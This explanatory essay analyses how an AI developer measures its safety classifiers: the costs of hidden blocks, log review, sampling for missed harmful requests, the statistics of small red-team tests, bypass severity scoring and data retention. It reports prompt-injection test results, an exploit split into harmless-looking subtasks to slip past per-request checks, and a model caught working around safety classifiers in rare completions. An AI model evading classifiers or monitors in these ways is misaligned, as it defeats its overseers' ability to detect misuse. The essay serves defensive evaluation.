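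However, this argument holds only if attackers don't notice the block, and the companies this safeguard targeted are unusually capable of detecting it. A frontier model developer can time the code it gets, give the same problem to a rival model, or compare answers from several accounts. It would also have known to look, because Anthropic had described the safeguard in a public document. Hiding the block would probably have worked better against amateurs than against well-funded laboratories.

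### What a hidden block costs

A user who can see that a request was wrongly blocked can use another model, reword the request or complain. If the block is hidden, the user may spend days debugging weak code, or give up on a good research idea because the model's version of it failed.

In the example, the visible block stops seven times as many harmless requests, so hiding it is better for honest users only if each mistaken hidden block does less than seven times as much damage as a mistaken visible one. A visible block with a fallback may take up a minute or two of a user's time, while a hidden one that leads to a bad design for a training run can waste days. By this estimate, Anthropic was right to switch to visible blocks, even if false positives increased.

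Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of those organisations' own requests affected would have been much higher, at roughly 30% if they sent an average amount of traffic, or about 3% if they sent ten times the average.

The policy would also have harmed people outside that group, because any AI researcher who got a poor answer from Fable would have had to wonder whether it was an ordinary mistake. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

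Hidden blocks can also distort research results and benchmarks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows how much even visible blocks can change a score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when the tester counted them as failures. *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long tasks, could report separate results for the tasks that Fable completed alone. This was possible only because Claude Code records each switch of model, and the evaluators had to search a separate log to find those records.

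Testers get no such record when a safeguard is hidden. Anyone running a benchmark of AI engineering would have measured the weakened model and reported the result as Fable's. That would be a problem for safety as well as for product comparisons, because governments and outside researchers use such tests to judge how much a model could accelerate AI development.

The operator also loses information, because users can't report a wrong block they don't know about. Anthropic's claim of very few false positives could therefore only have been based on its own measurements.

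An operator can keep much of the benefit of secrecy by hiding its detection methods while keeping its interventions visible. A detector that only records suspicious conversations for later review doesn't change any answers, so an attacker has nothing to probe. Anthropic uses such offline monitoring alongside its classifiers. Offline monitoring is also one of the few ways to find harmful requests that the classifiers let through.

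### What a log of blocks can show

Overblocks are easy to find because they are all in the log of blocked requests. When harm is rare, most blocks are wrong, so reading a random sample of a few hundred gives a good idea of what the guardrail is stopping by mistake.

Appeals add the user's purpose, which the log lacks. A reason code makes an appeal more useful. A nurse who knows that the biology classifier blocked a question can explain that it was about a patient's lab result, and a developer can count blocks by category and show the operator which rule is causing trouble. But the share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the share of blocks that are wrong, since many users leave without appealing and an attacker can appeal with a false story. Appeals also don't reveal misses, because users appeal only when they are blocked.

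Reviewers can still use the log to look for possible misses. If an account has five versions of a request blocked and a sixth gets through, the user may have worded an innocent question more clearly or found a bypass. A reviewer can often tell which by reading the sixth request.

A fallback makes the log harder to interpret, because the log may show a successful block even though the harm came through the other model. Anthropic found this in a browser test of Fable 5.1 and in the coding test described earlier. In the browser test, which was run with the usual protections against injection switched off, about a sixth of attempts fell back, and these accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. This doesn't always happen, since there was no real difference between fallback answers and Fable's own in another benchmark, run by Gray Swan. An operator should still record which model gave each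 answer and check the fallback's answers for misses.

### Sampling the requests that passed

Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests and blocks 90 of them. The other 10 are among the million requests it allows. Its reviewers have time to read 10,000 allowed requests, which they could choose at random or by taking those with the highest risk scores, just below the blocking threshold. Assume that half of the missed harmful requests are in this high-scoring group.

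| What the reviewers read | Misses found on average | Requests read per miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 at random | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| The 10,000 with the highest scores | 5 | 2,000 |

The random sample has about a 10% chance of containing any misses. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the reviewers would have to read about 259,000 randomly chosen requests. With the targeted sample, they find 50 times as many misses for the same work and read far fewer private conversations per miss.

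The targeted sample finds misses to learn from, but it is a poor way to estimate the total because it can't show how many misses have low scores. If the reviewers also read 10,000 of the other 990,000 requests at random, they will probably find no misses, and that result is compatible with up to about 300 more. The operator would know of 5 misses and 90 correct blocks, so the true miss rate, which is 10% here, could be anywhere from 5% to 77% as far as the operator can tell.

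Ranking requests by the guardrail's own score also puts the worst misses at the bottom of the list, because those are the harmful requests the classifier scored as very likely harmless. Ranking with a different detector helps, such as a slower language model that reads the whole conversation and what came of it. A slower model is more practical after the fact, when no user is waiting for an answer.

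To test Fable 5.1's classifiers, Anthropic used probes to find real traffic in which people were searching for software vulnerabilities. It then had a language model grade that traffic and combined the results in a way meant to protect users' privacy. By monitoring internal traffic, Anthropic also caught Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers in fewer than one in 10,000 completions, so a random sample of a few hundred would almost certainly have missed it.

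### How much a small test can show

Operators also estimate misses by sending harmful examples that they have collected or written. These tests are often smaller than they look.

In Anthropic's March test of auto mode, the classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, or about nine of 52. With so few actions, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result) runs from about 9% to 30%. If a later version missed five of another 52, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

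A test with no misses gives only an upper limit on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives an upper limit of roughly 3 ÷ *n*. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts with no misses.

Anthropic reported that none of Trajectory Labs' 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. By this rule, the true success rate would be under about 0.4%. But the attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and repeating a scenario gives less information than testing a new one. If every scenario either always works or never does, the test contains only 72 independent attempts, and the limit rises to about 4%.

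The real figure depends on how similar the repeats are. If the results of two runs of the same scenario have a correlation of ρ, the 720 attempts are equivalent to 720 ÷ (1 + 9ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, that is about 131, which gives a limit of 2.3%.

Anthropic's browser test suggests that the correlation is far from zero. Anthropic ran each of 110 scenarios ten times, and all 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came from 10 of them. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the 29 successes would typically have come from about 26 scenarios.

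The average success rate per attempt can also understate the risk from a persistent attacker. In one of the coding tests, 2.05% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 with injection checks switched on. But the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 18 of them.

### Reported bypasses and their severity

Outsiders may find misses that the operator's own searches overlook, especially if they are paid for what they find. When Fable returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme on the security platform HackerOne where researchers could submit possible bypasses, and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. A report shows that a bypass exists but not how many people are using it. To find that out, the operator has to have kept past conversations and search them for the same technique.

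The operator also has to decide which reports are urgent. In June, Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria.

| Criterion | What raises the score |
| --- | --- |
| Capability gain | The bypass takes an attacker further beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works for more targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with AI |
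| Discoverability | An attacker can obtain the technique more easily |

A fuller draft from Anthropic, published after Fable's return, adds the four scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding points is like multiplying risks. This makes sense because a powerful technique does much more harm if it is also easy to find.

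Scoring starts with capability gain. If the gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0, however easy the bypass is to find and use. The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass would have been serious if it had led a model to the flaw before anyone else could find it. The same bypass would score zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

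By that standard, the flaws described in Amazon's June report would score zero, because weaker models found them too. The technique's score would depend on whether the reviewer considers what the researchers obtained with it or what others might obtain.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example when no quick fix exists or when several bypasses are more dangerous together, but they can't lower it. This makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing result. A conflict of interest remains, however, because the developer may still assign the four scores, and a zero for capability gain is enough to determine the level. Scores from an independent reviewer would be more convincing.

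Anthropic used the same four criteria in September, when it said it had found no evidence of a critical bypass of Fable 5.1. That does not rule out a bypass one level below critical.

### Keeping conversations for review

Some misuse can't be detected from any single conversation. When Trajectory Labs' testers split an exploit into tasks that each looked harmless, their requests to Fable 5.1 never included the target or the goal, so no check on one request could have revealed the plan. To detect such misuse, the operator has to store requests and compare them over time and between accounts.

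This is Anthropic's reason for the 30-day retention rule introduced with Fable 5. According to Forrester, the rule overrode earlier agreements not to store business customers' data. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Under the current policy, set out in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep it. So if someone reports a bypass two months after attackers began using it, most of the early evidence will be gone.

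Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier hold confidential records, and many businesses objected. The rule also reduced outside scrutiny of the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the test's secret questions.

Under the compromise Anthropic announced in September, customers can store the retained conversations in their own cloud. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that they can hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen login details. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff can investigate without anyone at Anthropic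 reading the conversations. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

This works well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if its login details have been stolen, and its staff can judge better than Anthropic's whether a strange request came from a colleague. It works less well when the customer is the culprit, because the warning goes to the people responsible. The systems could also miss an attack spread across accounts at several companies if they analyse each customer's data separately.

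Anthropic planned to phase in the system from the autumn. For customers temporarily exempt from storage, the classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but Anthropic can't look back for what the classifiers missed.
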